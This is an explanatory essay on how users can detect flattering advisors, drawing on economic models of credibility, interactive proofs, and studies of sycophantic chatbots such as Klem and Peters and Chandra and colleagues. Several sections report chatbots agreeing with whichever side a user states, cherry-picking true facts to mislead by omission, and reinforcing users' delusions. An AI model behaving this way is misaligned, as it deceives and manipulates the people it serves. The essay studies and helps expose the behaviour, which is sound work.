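*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an advisor who may be a friend or an enemy. The advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and an enemy may do this too until it chooses to exploit its credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) say in their summary of this research that trust-building typically comes before exploitation. If enemies and friends both answer small questions truthfully, ten correct answers to such questions leave the user as unsure as she was at the start. An enemy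 will lie when it gains more from lying than it loses in trust, so the user is most at risk when she asks an unusually important question.

This result depends on the user finding out after each answer whether it was true. That feedback gives an enemy a reason to be accurate for a while. A lone user often never finds out, and a flatterer whose answers she can't check doesn't need to build a record of accuracy before it starts to flatter.

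Concern for reputation can also make an honest advisor lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice. So she may recommend affirmative action anyway, only to keep her influence over later decisions.

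In Morris's model, an advisor is either good, and wants what the user wants, or bad, and always wants the same decision. Both kinds have evidence that is right with a fixed probability, and the user eventually learns the truth. Suppose instead that the bad advisor is a flatterer who always says "you're right", and that the good one honestly reports evidence that is right 75% of the time. The user starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely. If the advisor agrees with her, the chance that it is good falls to 20% if she turns out to be wrong, and to 43% even if she turns out to be right. Only disagreement raises the chance, in this case to 100%, because the flatterer never disagrees.

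An honest advisor therefore loses credibility by agreeing, even when agreement is correct. If it cares enough about later questions, it will sometimes disagree even when its evidence supports the user. Disagreement then becomes weaker evidence about the facts, and agreement makes an advisor seem even more likely to be a flatterer, so the flatterer begins to disagree as well. Morris proves that when the later decision matters enough, the two kinds of advisor end up sounding the same and the first round of advice conveys no information. A user who screens for flatterers by counting agreements may therefore cause honest advisors to disagree when they should agree.

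This outcome depends on three assumptions: the user knows which way a bad advisor would lean, the advisor's evidence is uncertain and can't be proved, and the honest advisor doesn't value telling the truth for its own sake. Morris notes that an honest advisor who did value truth-telling would be more likely to stand out. The outcome would also change if bad advisors wanted the user to be wrong, as Sobel's enemy does, because telling the truth would then carry no stigma.

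An advisor can also drift toward the user's opinion because the user grades the advisor. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) considers a firm that wants its workers to put effort into finding things out but cannot measure their results objectively. It relies on a supervisor's judgment instead, which gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. A worker rewarded for matching her supervisor's estimate should report her best guess of that estimate. If she has no hint of what the supervisor thinks, her own findings may be her best guess, since both are estimating the same thing. Once she has a hint, her best guess moves toward it.

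This argument assumes that the person being advised also grades the advice, using her own opinion as the standard. Raters who compare chatbot answers on subjects they can't check are in much the same position. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a firm can get both effort and honesty with a well-designed contract. A developer might be able to design an advisor's rewards that way, but a user can't change those rewards during a conversation.

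*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that a source can benefit from agreeing with its audience even when nobody enjoys the agreement. In the model, news outlets want a reputation for accuracy, and consumers reasonably judge them partly by whether their reports fit what consumers already believe. Suppose a user is 80% sure that fasting works, and that her belief is well founded. A perfectly informed, honest source would agree with her 80% of the time. An honest source that is right only 60% of the time would agree with her 56% of the time, because its mistakes often contradict her. If she starts with even odds between the two, agreement raises the probability that she has the better source to 59%, and disagreement lowers it to 31%. A poor source that wants to look good therefore has a reason to agree with her.

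This argument assumes that the question has two possible answers and that the user already thinks one is more likely. Cheng and Reshidi point out that the inference can run the other way for numerical estimates, because a better-informed source has more reason to move away from what she expected. The argument also depends on how often she learns the truth by other means. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence, which a user who has only the conversation lacks.

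### Strategic players and trained habits

These results assume an equilibrium, in which the user knows the advisor's rule for choosing its words and the advisor knows how she will respond. Some models of long relationships assume even more. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), each player can essentially observe the other's full strategy after every round, so the user would see both what the advisor said and what it would have said if the facts had been different. In an ordinary conversation, she sees one answer and has to guess the rule.

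Babbling also depends on every advisor being purely strategic. Sobel's lecture notes describe two small changes to the standard model. One adds a few senders who always tell the truth and a few receivers who always believe them, and the other slightly lowers senders' payoffs when they lie. Under some further conditions, either change rules out babbling when the standard model also has a more informative equilibrium. In the fund example, only the equilibrium with three messages would survive. If the bias is so large that babbling is the only equilibrium, these changes don't rule it out.

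A chatbot departs from the theory in a more basic way, because its habits come from training and don't depend on working out how far a particular user discounts its praise. If it regularly shifts its estimates some fraction of the way toward her stated view, she can measure the shift and correct for it, as she could with an advisor who always adds five points. GPT-5.4-mini also behaved unlike a strategic flatterer, since it agreed with users less often when told to put accuracy first. That instruction is cheap talk too, and an advisor that wanted only approval would follow it only if doing so pleased the user more than agreeing with her did.

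Training could still push a chatbot toward what a strategic flatterer would do, since developers keep adjusting models in response to how users react. But a strategic flatterer that expected a user to ask the same question twice, with opposite opinions, would give matching answers, while a chatbot that has only learned to lean toward the user's stated opinion would give different ones.

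## The case for yes: change your stated opinion and see whether the answer follows

Around 100 AD, the Greek essayist Plutarch described a way to expose a companion who agrees with whatever he hears, in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*). He advises a man who suspects a companion of flattery to pretend to change his own mind. The man should criticize a friend and later praise him, or talk of leaving public life and then of returning to it. A flatterer will go along every time. In Frank Cole Babbitt's 1927 translation, "like a mirror, he only catches the images of alien feelings." When he hears the criticism, he exclaims that he took a dislike to the friend long ago, and when he hears the praise, he says he shares the pleasure.

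Plutarch also gives an example in which the change of opinion was real. When Plato first came to Syracuse, its ruler Dionysius was keen on philosophy, and the palace filled with people drawing geometrical figures in the dust. Then Dionysius gave up philosophy for wine, and his courtiers lost interest in learning too. He could have recognized them as flatterers by remembering what they used to admire. The hosts of the Athenian politician Alcibiades couldn't make that comparison, because each saw only the behavior meant for him. Alcibiades lived austerely in Sparta and luxuriously with a Persian governor in Asia.

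### Why the user needn't know the truth

To test a chatbot, a user can ask it the same question in two new chats. She says in one that fasting works and in the other that it doesn't, then checks whether the chatbot agrees with her both times.

Take the honest advisor from the earlier example, who is right 80% of the time and ignores her opinion. To agree with both statements, it has to answer "yes" in one chat and "no" in the other, so it must be right once and wrong once. If fasting works, it has to be right in the first chat and wrong in the second. If fasting doesn't work, it has to be wrong in the first and right in the second. When the two runs are independent, the probability is the same in both cases:

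$$0.8\times0.2=0.2\times0.8=0.16.$$

A flatterer who always agrees will agree with both statements, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.16 = 6.25. A user who started from even odds should now be 86% sure that her advisor is a flatterer. If she gets the same result on three different questions, the ratio is 6.25³, or about 244, and she should be 99.6% sure.

She doesn't need to know the truth about fasting, because it makes no difference to the calculation. She also doesn't have to believe either answer, so she avoids Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. She barely needs to know how accurate an honest advisor would be. An honest advisor with accuracy *a* agrees with both statements with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 1/4. The ratio is therefore at least 4, and it is about 21 for an advisor who is right 95% of the time. If the advisor had instead agreed with her on two separate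 questions, the ratio would have been 4. Agreement with both opinions on one question is therefore stronger evidence of flattery than agreement on two separate questions, unless the honest advisor is only guessing.

She has to check which way the answers moved, because the honest advisor also disagrees with both statements 16% of the time, and a flatterer wouldn't do that.

Real flatterers don't always agree, which weakens the test. Suppose an advisor flatters half the time and otherwise answers like the honest one. It agrees with the true statement 90% of the time and with the false one 60% of the time, so it agrees with both 54% of the time. The likelihood ratio for agreeing with both falls from 6.25 to about 3.4.

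### What chatbots do when the user changes sides

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a version of this test on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who was at fault, and used one telling from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night with her coworkers. They entered each telling in a fresh conversation and asked the chatbot to say whether the narrator was at fault. Gemini said neither narrator was at fault in about 21% of the conflicts, Claude in 38%, DeepSeek in 43% and ChatGPT in 45%.

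The same models behaved quite differently through the programming interface that most researchers use. There, ChatGPT told both sides they were not at fault in only 20% of conflicts, and DeepSeek did so in 82%. A published score may therefore be a poor guide to the product a user talks to, but she can test that product directly with her own swap.

An honest advisor would sometimes clear both sides, because some quarrels are nobody's fault and two tellings of a quarrel contain different facts. To interpret these rates, we need to know how often. Naveed and Fain provide a rough answer. They ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.4-mini under four sets of instructions. It cleared both sides in 19.4% of 1,591 conflicts when told to put accuracy first, 24.6% with no special instructions, 40.7% when told to be supportive, and 62.7% when told to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

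If the accuracy-first version stands in for the honest advisor, each conflict in which the chatbot clears both sides favors the strongest flatterer by a ratio of about 3.2. Three in a row give odds of about 34 to 1, well short of 244. The user also has to count the conflicts in which the chatbot doesn't clear both sides, since those are evidence of honesty. With both kinds counted, she would typically need five or six conflicts to tell the strongest flatterer from the accuracy-first version at odds of ten to one, and about 280 to tell the ordinary version from it.

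Changing your stated opinion can therefore expose an obvious flatterer in an afternoon, but if you compare only yes-or-no verdicts, it is nearly useless for detecting a slight bias toward your opinion. Comparing the full replies should help, since a chatbot can give the same verdict twice and still change which considerations it mentions. Conlon and Schwardmann's test compared full replies, though it pooled 30 decisions for each model.

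### What can spoil the test

The 16% figure is based on the assumption that an honest advisor's mistakes in one chat are unrelated to its mistakes in the other. But chatbots tend to repeat their mistakes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got wrong both times it was asked. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of the answers. This makes a single swap more informative, because an honest advisor that repeats its mistakes will rarely agree with both sides by accident.

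A user gains little by repeating the swap on the same question. Klem and Peters put every conflict to each chatbot three times, and in 91.4% of cases all three attempts gave the same result. If the attempts had been independent, with the same overall rates, all three would have matched in only about a third of cases. A user who wants odds of 244 to 1 therefore needs to try the swap on three different questions.

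Memory features can completely hide flattery. Suppose the chatbot has stored the user's real opinion and favors it in both chats. It will agree with her when she states that opinion and disagree when she pretends to hold the opposite one, so it will look like an honest advisor with a settled view. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that a one-paragraph profile matching the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that information about the user generally increased agreement, although it made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. She should turn memory off before trying a swap.

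Using one conversation for both statements causes a similar problem. A chatbot tends to stick to its earlier answer, whereas Plutarch's flatterer changes sides even though he remembers what he said before. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven models transcripts containing a question, an answer and a follow-up line from a user, and had them answer again. Some of the questions were short moral stories on which a model's own verdicts varied. When the transcript contained the model's less usual verdict and the user applied no pressure, the model returned to its usual verdict only about half as often as it would have if it had answered afresh. When the transcript also gave reasons for the verdict, the figure was about 40%.

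A flattering chatbot that has already agreed with the user may stick to its answer out of consistency, and she will mistake this for honesty. If it changes its answer, she doesn't know whether it is flattering her or correcting a mistake, because her second statement works as an objection and can prompt the chatbot to check its work. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found one model that reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, and another that gave up correct answers without showing any work. If she states each opinion in a separate chat, the chatbot has no earlier answer to defend or correct.

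The user also has to state the opposite opinion, not just express doubt, because models that pass one test may fail the other. In Huang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed hesitant doubt. A user who only asked it whether it was sure would have found it quite steady. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opposite view and 22 for doubt. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

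The result also depends on which question she asks. The same models were about 40 points more likely to follow a stated opinion on stories where their own verdicts varied than on those where they always gave the same verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten stories where its verdicts varied most, compared with about 25 on average. If she tests her advisor on something well established, it may pass and still follow her opinion on the open question she cares about.

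Finally, the calculation assumed that an honest advisor ignores her opinion. An advisor that rightly treats her opinion as evidence will sometimes follow it too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that chatbots do treat a user's claims as evidence but give them too much weight.

### A user who works out how much she is being flattered

In a long conversation, a user's opinion may waver on its own, and she can notice whether the answers waver with it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what a perfect reasoner would learn this way. They had in mind the real cases of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both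 men eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, but their delusions continued. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether an ideal reasoner would also fail in this situation.

Their simulated user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but she starts out thinking that either answer is equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
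2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each points toward the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot picks something to tell her. With probability *π*, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she just stated, even if the claim is false. Otherwise it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She revises her belief by Bayes' rule.

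Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

The model begins with a naive user, who takes the chatbot to be impartial. Each claim she hears multiplies or divides her odds by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. After 12 more claims on one side than on the other, her odds are about 130 to 1, past the 99% mark. If the chatbot really is impartial, she reaches false certainty less than 1% of the time. If it always flatters her, she reaches it half the time, because the replies amplify whichever opinion she happened to state early. Even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

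Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of her opinion. It misled her less often than the flattering one at every rate, so invention alone doesn't explain the effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A Bayesian who sees examples chosen to fit her hypothesis, but takes them for a fair sample of the world, becomes surer of the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth.

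The second, informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, except for its sycophancy rate, *π*. She starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and she updates her beliefs about the chatbot and about vaccines together. On average she learns the rate, because a sycophantic chatbot's replies are correlated with her messages. She becomes increasingly confident that vaccines are safe when the rate is low enough for her to trust the chatbot, but when it is high, she discounts the replies and her confidence stays near 50%.

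While a user is undecided, she states both opinions over the course of the conversation, so she can see whether the replies follow without deliberately switching. She loses this comparison as she becomes certain, because at 99% confidence she states the other opinion only about once in 100 rounds.

The informed user is much safer than the naive one, reaching false certainty in fewer than about 1.5% of conversations at every sycophancy rate. Even so, at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 she did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The risk fell once the rate reached 0.6, because she quickly notices nearly constant flattery. A chatbot that flatters less often also gives her some honest evidence, so she has a reason to keep listening to it. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put the rate between 0.5 and 0.7.

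The setup is a large part of why these figures are small. If a user understands the chatbot correctly, the odds she gives to the false answer behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, which on average neither grows nor shrinks. A gambler who starts with $1 can reach $99 at most one time in 99. Her chance of reaching 99% false certainty, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible, therefore can't exceed about 1%. If Chandra and colleagues had used a threshold of 90% confidence, the limit would have been one in nine. The limit also depends on her knowing how the chatbot selects its claims, which no real user knows.

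### The factual flatterer

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the chatbot from inventing anything. This factual flatterer has two true facts and reports one, choosing a fact that supports the user if either does. It misled naive users less often than the inventing flatterer did, but still significantly more often than an impartial chatbot, even at a sycophancy rate of 0.1. It misled informed users more often than the inventing flatterer did, and their risk kept rising with the sycophancy rate instead of falling at high rates. That risk was significantly above the impartial level at rates of 0.2 and higher, but stayed below about 1.5%.

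Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects true facts, and the numbers in their model support this. A constant flatterer that can invent claims supports the user every time. A factual flatterer can support her only if at least one of the two facts it has drawn does. This happens 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²) if she says that vaccines are safe and 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²) if she says that they are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would support her 60% and 40% of the time. If she is equally likely to state either opinion, the averages are 74% for the factual flatterer and 50% for the impartial chatbot. A supportive reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of factual flattery, compared with 2 for the inventing flatterer. An unsupportive reply would rule out a constant inventing flatterer but only about halve the odds of a factual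 one.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach similar conclusions with a model in which belief changes continuously. They write the user's conviction as *H*, the logarithm of her odds, which is zero when she is undecided. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her own fondness for flattery. Without the chatbot, she would drift from either view to the other at a rate *r*. Near the undecided point, their equation reduces to

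$$\frac{dH}{dt}\approx(a-2r)\,H.$$

If *a* is below 2*r*, a slight lean fades away. If it is above 2*r*, the lean grows until the user is strongly convinced one way or the other. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity as a test. While still undecided, the user would start several separate discussions, each with a slight bias, and see whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence. Random variation can also make their simulated conversations diverge, so she would need to check that the evidence follows the bias she gave each one. They too find that a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts is harder to deal with, because requiring it to use trustworthy sources doesn't solve the problem.

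### Learning about the advisor but not the question

Suppose the user tells the chatbot that fasting works, then that it doesn't, and the chatbot agrees both times. The honest advisor in the example does this 16% of the time and the constant flatterer does it every time, whether or not fasting works. The result is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot is a flatterer, but no evidence about whether fasting works. Similarly, when Chandra and colleagues' informed user talks to a constant flatterer that invents its claims, she ends up sure that it flatters her but still at 50% about vaccines.

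She learns more if the advisor passes. Two matching answers rule out the constant flatterer, so she can be 80% confident in the answer, as she would be with an honest advisor. Agreement from an advisor she knew nothing about justified only 60% confidence. If the two runs were independent, matching answers would justify 94%, since the honest advisor is right both times 64% of the time and wrong both times 4%. The persistent errors that Tran found are a reason to stay closer to 80%.

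A partial flatterer may reveal more than it appears to, at least when the answer is a number. Suppose the user says that she expects a diet to take off two kilograms, and the advisor answers four. In a fresh chat she says ten, and it answers eight. If the advisor always moves the same fraction *s* of the way from its own estimate *m* to hers, then

$$4=(1-s)m+2s,\qquad 8=(1-s)m+10s.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *s* = 1/2, and then *m* = 6, which is the advisor's own estimate, though it never stated it. This method works only if the advisor shifts by the same fraction in both directions. It fails for a full flatterer because when *s* is 1, *m* disappears from both equations and the answers are two and ten.

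Much the same is true of the factual flatterer. Suppose Chandra and colleagues' user stated the two opinions in turn, whatever she believed. A constant factual flatterer would then give her a fact pointing toward the truth 84% of the time when she said vaccines are safe and 36% of the time when she said they are dangerous. The average is 60%, the same as for an impartial chatbot, so alternating would cancel out the flattery. But this result depends on the chatbot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could almost always find support for either side, and only 50.3% of its replies would point toward the truth. On a subject as heavily studied as fasting, a chatbot has far more than ten facts to choose from.

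## The case for a partial yes: claims that can be checked as they are made

Suppose a user thinks that 8,051 is not a prime number, and her advisor replies that she is right, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The advisor may have said so only to please her, but she can do the multiplication herself. Whenever she can follow every step of an argument, a calculation or a proof, she can ignore the advisor's motives. Goldman's direct justification works well here, and she doesn't need an opinion swap.

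Computer scientists have built a theory of proof on this kind of distrust. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) describes a prover, who makes a claim, and a verifier, who believes nothing the prover says without checking it. A proof system must let a prover convince the verifier of true claims and must stop every prover, however clever, from convincing her of a false one, except with some small probability. The multiplication meets both requirements in one line. In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a verifier who can ask questions can also check claims for which nobody knows how to write a short proof.

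### Two balls behind her back

Suppose the user is red-green color-blind and has two balls that look identical to her. Her advisor says that one is red and the other green. She shows the advisor one ball in each hand, then puts them behind her back and either swaps them or doesn't, at random. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the balls differ in color, an advisor with normal sight will always answer correctly. If they are identical, the advisor can only guess and will be right half the time. Each correct answer therefore doubles the odds that the balls differ. The chance that a bluffer answers correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

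The test works because the claim has a consequence she can check (the advisor can tell when she swaps the balls) and because she makes a random choice that the advisor can't see. If she swapped them every other time, a bluffer would soon notice. Goldreich points out that predictable questions make the conversation pointless, since the prover could work them out in advance and hand over the answers in writing. Because her choice is random and hidden, even a flatterer that knows she hopes the balls differ can't use that to guess whether she swapped them.

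### How much a distrustful user can verify

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) applies the same kind of test to numbers. A square number divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4, so a prover who claims that the remainder is never 3 is right. To test the claim, the verifier secretly picks a square that 7 doesn't divide, tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply it by 3, and tells the prover only the remainder of the result. The remainder is 1, 2 or 4 if she didn't multiply and 3, 5 or 6 if she did, so the prover can always tell which she did. If he had falsely claimed that the remainder is never 2, she would have used 2 as the multiplier. The remainder would then have been 1, 2 or 4 either way, and he would have had to guess.

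When the divisor is 7, she could list the remainders herself. But the test also works when the divisor has hundreds of digits and she doesn't know its factors, which leaves her no practical way to settle the question alone. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that she needs to trust only the randomness of her own coin tosses.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that this method lets a verifier check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than anyone could wait. Arora and Barak explain the main technique in *Computational Complexity* (2007). It forces a liar to defend one falsehood with another until the verifier reaches one she can check herself.

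For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of *x* + *y* + *xy*, with *x* and *y* each 0 or 1, add up to 7, when the real total is 5. The verifier asks for a formula that gives the sum of the two *y* cases for any *x*. The true formula is 3*x* + 1, but its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. To support his claim of 7, the prover has to offer a false formula, such as 3*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 5. The verifier then picks a number at random, say 10, and works out the sum for *x* = 10 herself. She gets 31, but his formula gives 32. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula could pass this check for at most one choice of number.

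She could have added up the four cases for two unknowns herself. With 100 unknowns there are more than 10³⁰ cases, but she needs only about 100 rounds of this questioning, each fixing one unknown, and one calculation at the end.

The verifier can announce her random number in this test because the prover has already committed to a formula. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that, in principle, any claim a verifier can check by hiding her random choices also has a test in which she reveals them as she makes them. The only requirement is that the prover can't predict her choices.

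She can verify even more if she has two provers who can't communicate while she questions them. Arora and Barak compare this to the police interviewing two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may agree on a story beforehand, so two fresh chats with the same model would qualify if memory is off. She can repeat a question from the first chat in the second to see whether the answer depended on what she had said earlier in the first chat.

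### Checking a program with little more than its own answers

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) brought this approach to software. Proving that a large program never makes a mistake is often impractical, but a user may only need to know whether a particular answer is right. She can use a checker, a procedure that examines the answer and may query the program further. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition. The checker must approve the answer if the program is always correct and report an error if the answer is wrong, in each case with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses *k*.

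Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker must run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Otherwise the user could run another program she already trusts and compare the answers. Running the same program twice doesn't help, because a programming error will produce the same wrong answer both times.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in 1977. Suppose a caterer has 1,000 customers, 1,000 dishes and 1,000 ingredients. Table *A* lists how many portions of each dish each customer ordered, and table *B* lists how much of each ingredient goes into a portion of each dish. A program combines them into table *C*, which lists how much of each ingredient each customer's order needs. This is matrix multiplication, and the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications.

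To check the result, the caterer tosses a coin for each ingredient and keeps those that come up heads. She adds up the weight of the kept ingredients in a portion of each dish, then uses the orders to work out a total for each customer. Finally, she adds up the same ingredients in each customer's row of *C* and compares the totals. If *r* is the list of coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, she is checking whether

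$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

This takes about a million multiplications and some addition. If *C* is right, the totals always match. Now suppose she tosses the coin for sugar last, and *C* has the wrong sugar figure for one customer. Heads includes the sugar error in the comparison and tails leaves it out, so that customer's totals can match for at most one of the two results. A wrong table therefore passes at most half the time, and the chance that it passes 20 sets of tosses in a row is at most about one in a million.

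Kompella and Adleman's own checker relies more heavily on the program's answers. It checks the calculation behind RSA encryption, which raises a number to a large power and takes a remainder. In a simplified example without the remainder, the program gives 16,807 for 7⁵. The user picks another power at random, say 3, and asks for 7³ and 7⁸. The answers for 7⁵ and 7³ multiplied together should equal the answer for 7⁸, and 16,807 × 343 is 5,764,801.

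A program that answered 1 to everything would also pass, because 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore starts with cases it can compute itself, such as 7¹ = 7, and uses them to test the program on larger and larger powers. Roxanne had no answers she had checked herself, because she never looked in the tank. Once the user has confirmed a few answers by her own arithmetic, agreement among the program's other answers becomes evidence that they are correct.

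Even then, as Arora and Barak stress, passing the check shows only that this one answer is correct. The same program may be wrong about the next one.

### Questions to which she knows the answer

A user can also ask about things she already knows, as the nurse did with the dosage. Suppose the nurse states ten wrong dosages and the advisor corrects all ten. An advisor that agreed with wrong statements 30% of the time would correct all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, so she has good evidence that hers agrees less often than that, at least on dosages.

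In some parts of mathematics, success on one set of questions does carry over to others. The lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* discuss functions for which *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*), such as multiplication by a fixed number. If a program is right on most inputs to such a function, a user can get reliable answers on all of them. To find 17 times *x*, she picks a random number *r*, asks for 17 × (*x* + *r*) and 17 × *r*, and subtracts. In arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, each question is equally likely to be any the program could be asked. The program isn't given *x* itself, so it can't do well on easy inputs and badly on hers. If it errs on 1% of inputs, both answers will be right at least 98% of the time.

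Nobody knows how to disguise a question about a marriage as two random questions from a set that the advisor usually gets right. An advisor can be firm about dosages, which have settled answers, and still flatter a user about their marriage, which doesn't. Training may encourage this, since raters can only penalize a chatbot for giving way on facts they know. Huang and Zhang's moral stories showed a similar gap between settled and open questions. An advisor that is honest about everything and one that flatters only on open questions would both correct the nurse ten times out of ten, so the test can't distinguish them.

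She can do better by asking questions that she already knows the answers to and that resemble the one she cares about. Someone who wants advice about opening a café could describe a café she opened and closed years ago, present it as a new idea, and see whether the advisor spots what went wrong. This is still weak evidence, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and an honest advisor can miss a flaw. She would need to repeat the test with several old plans, and most people don't have enough similar ones.

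### Proofs and poems

Goldreich describes a traditional proof as a series of statements that either are commonly agreed or follow from earlier ones by commonly agreed rules. A user and her advisor can agree on such rules for a proof or a calculation before either knows the result. She can check code almost as well by running it, although it may still fail in cases she didn't think to try. But no agreed rules determine whether a poem is good, who was to blame for a quarrel, or whether she should invest her savings in a business plan.

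A single answer often mixes claims a user can check with claims she can't. She can check that 200 customers spending $6 each would bring in $1,200 a day, but not that 200 people will come. She can reread the message that started a quarrel, but that may not settle whether it was cruel. Which claims can be checked also depends on the user. A proof protects only someone who asks for it and can follow it. Mathematics is as checkable as any subject, yet Allan Brooks came to believe in a mathematical discovery he hadn't made.

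A test can also seem to prove more than it does. In a story Goldreich tells, Athena claims that nectar from the new silver-coated jars on Olympus tastes worse than nectar from the old gold-decorated ones. Zeus has her served a hundred glasses, each filled at random from an old jar or a new one, and she correctly names the source of every glass. The gods conclude that her claim was right, but the test shows only that she can tell the two apart. She could have passed it even if she preferred the nectar from the new jars.

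A poet could run a similar test by showing the advisor two drafts in several new chats, in random order each time, without saying which she prefers. If the advisor always picks the same draft, it is responding to something in the text, but that draft may not be the better one.

A user can check arithmetic herself and catch an advisor that agrees with her mistake, but she has no similar check when it agrees that her sister was in the wrong. Flattery probably does most of its harm on questions of this second kind.

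Checking an advisor's statements one by one also doesn't protect the user from a factual flatterer, which misleads by leaving things out. Nothing an advisor leaves out can invalidate a proof or change the product of 83 and 97. But to rely on either of the fasting replies, the user would have to know that no important evidence is missing. Goldreich notes that it is usually easy to prove that something exists, by producing it, and much harder to prove that it doesn't.

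Interactive proofs can do even this in mathematics. The method that exposed the false total of 7 can also show that a logical formula has no solutions, by proving that the number of solutions is zero. But the verifier has the whole formula from the start, while the user who asks about fasting has only the studies her advisor chose to mention.

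## The case that users could notice but rarely do

An opinion swap takes a few minutes and requires no expertise, but it only helps users who suspect flattery enough to try it. Several research teams have set a chatbot's slant in advance, had people talk with it, and then asked for their impressions. Most participants noticed little. Some saw a difference but attributed it to their own questions, and others noticed the agreement and liked it.

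### Opposite instructions, similar reviews

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

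Compared with the other group, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% higher on how right they had been and 10% lower on willingness to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, reported 8% more trust in its competence, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

Everyone then wrote a short reflection on the chatbot. Some people called the flattering version "objective" or "fair", and people mentioned objectivity about equally often when writing about either version. Neither version was objective or fair, because its instructions had fixed the verdict before the conversation began.

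The flattering version raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical version did. But a user can't recognize this as a warning sign unless she has some idea how often an honest advisor would mention the other side, and each participant used only one chatbot.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from Reddit in which readers had blamed the narrator. Each person read one reply that sided with either the narrator or the readers. The reply's effect didn't differ significantly by whether people were told a human or an AI had written it, or by whether its tone was warm or machine-like. But flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. Cheng and colleagues measured this opinion rather than assigning it, so some people may have called the source objective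 because they liked its verdict.

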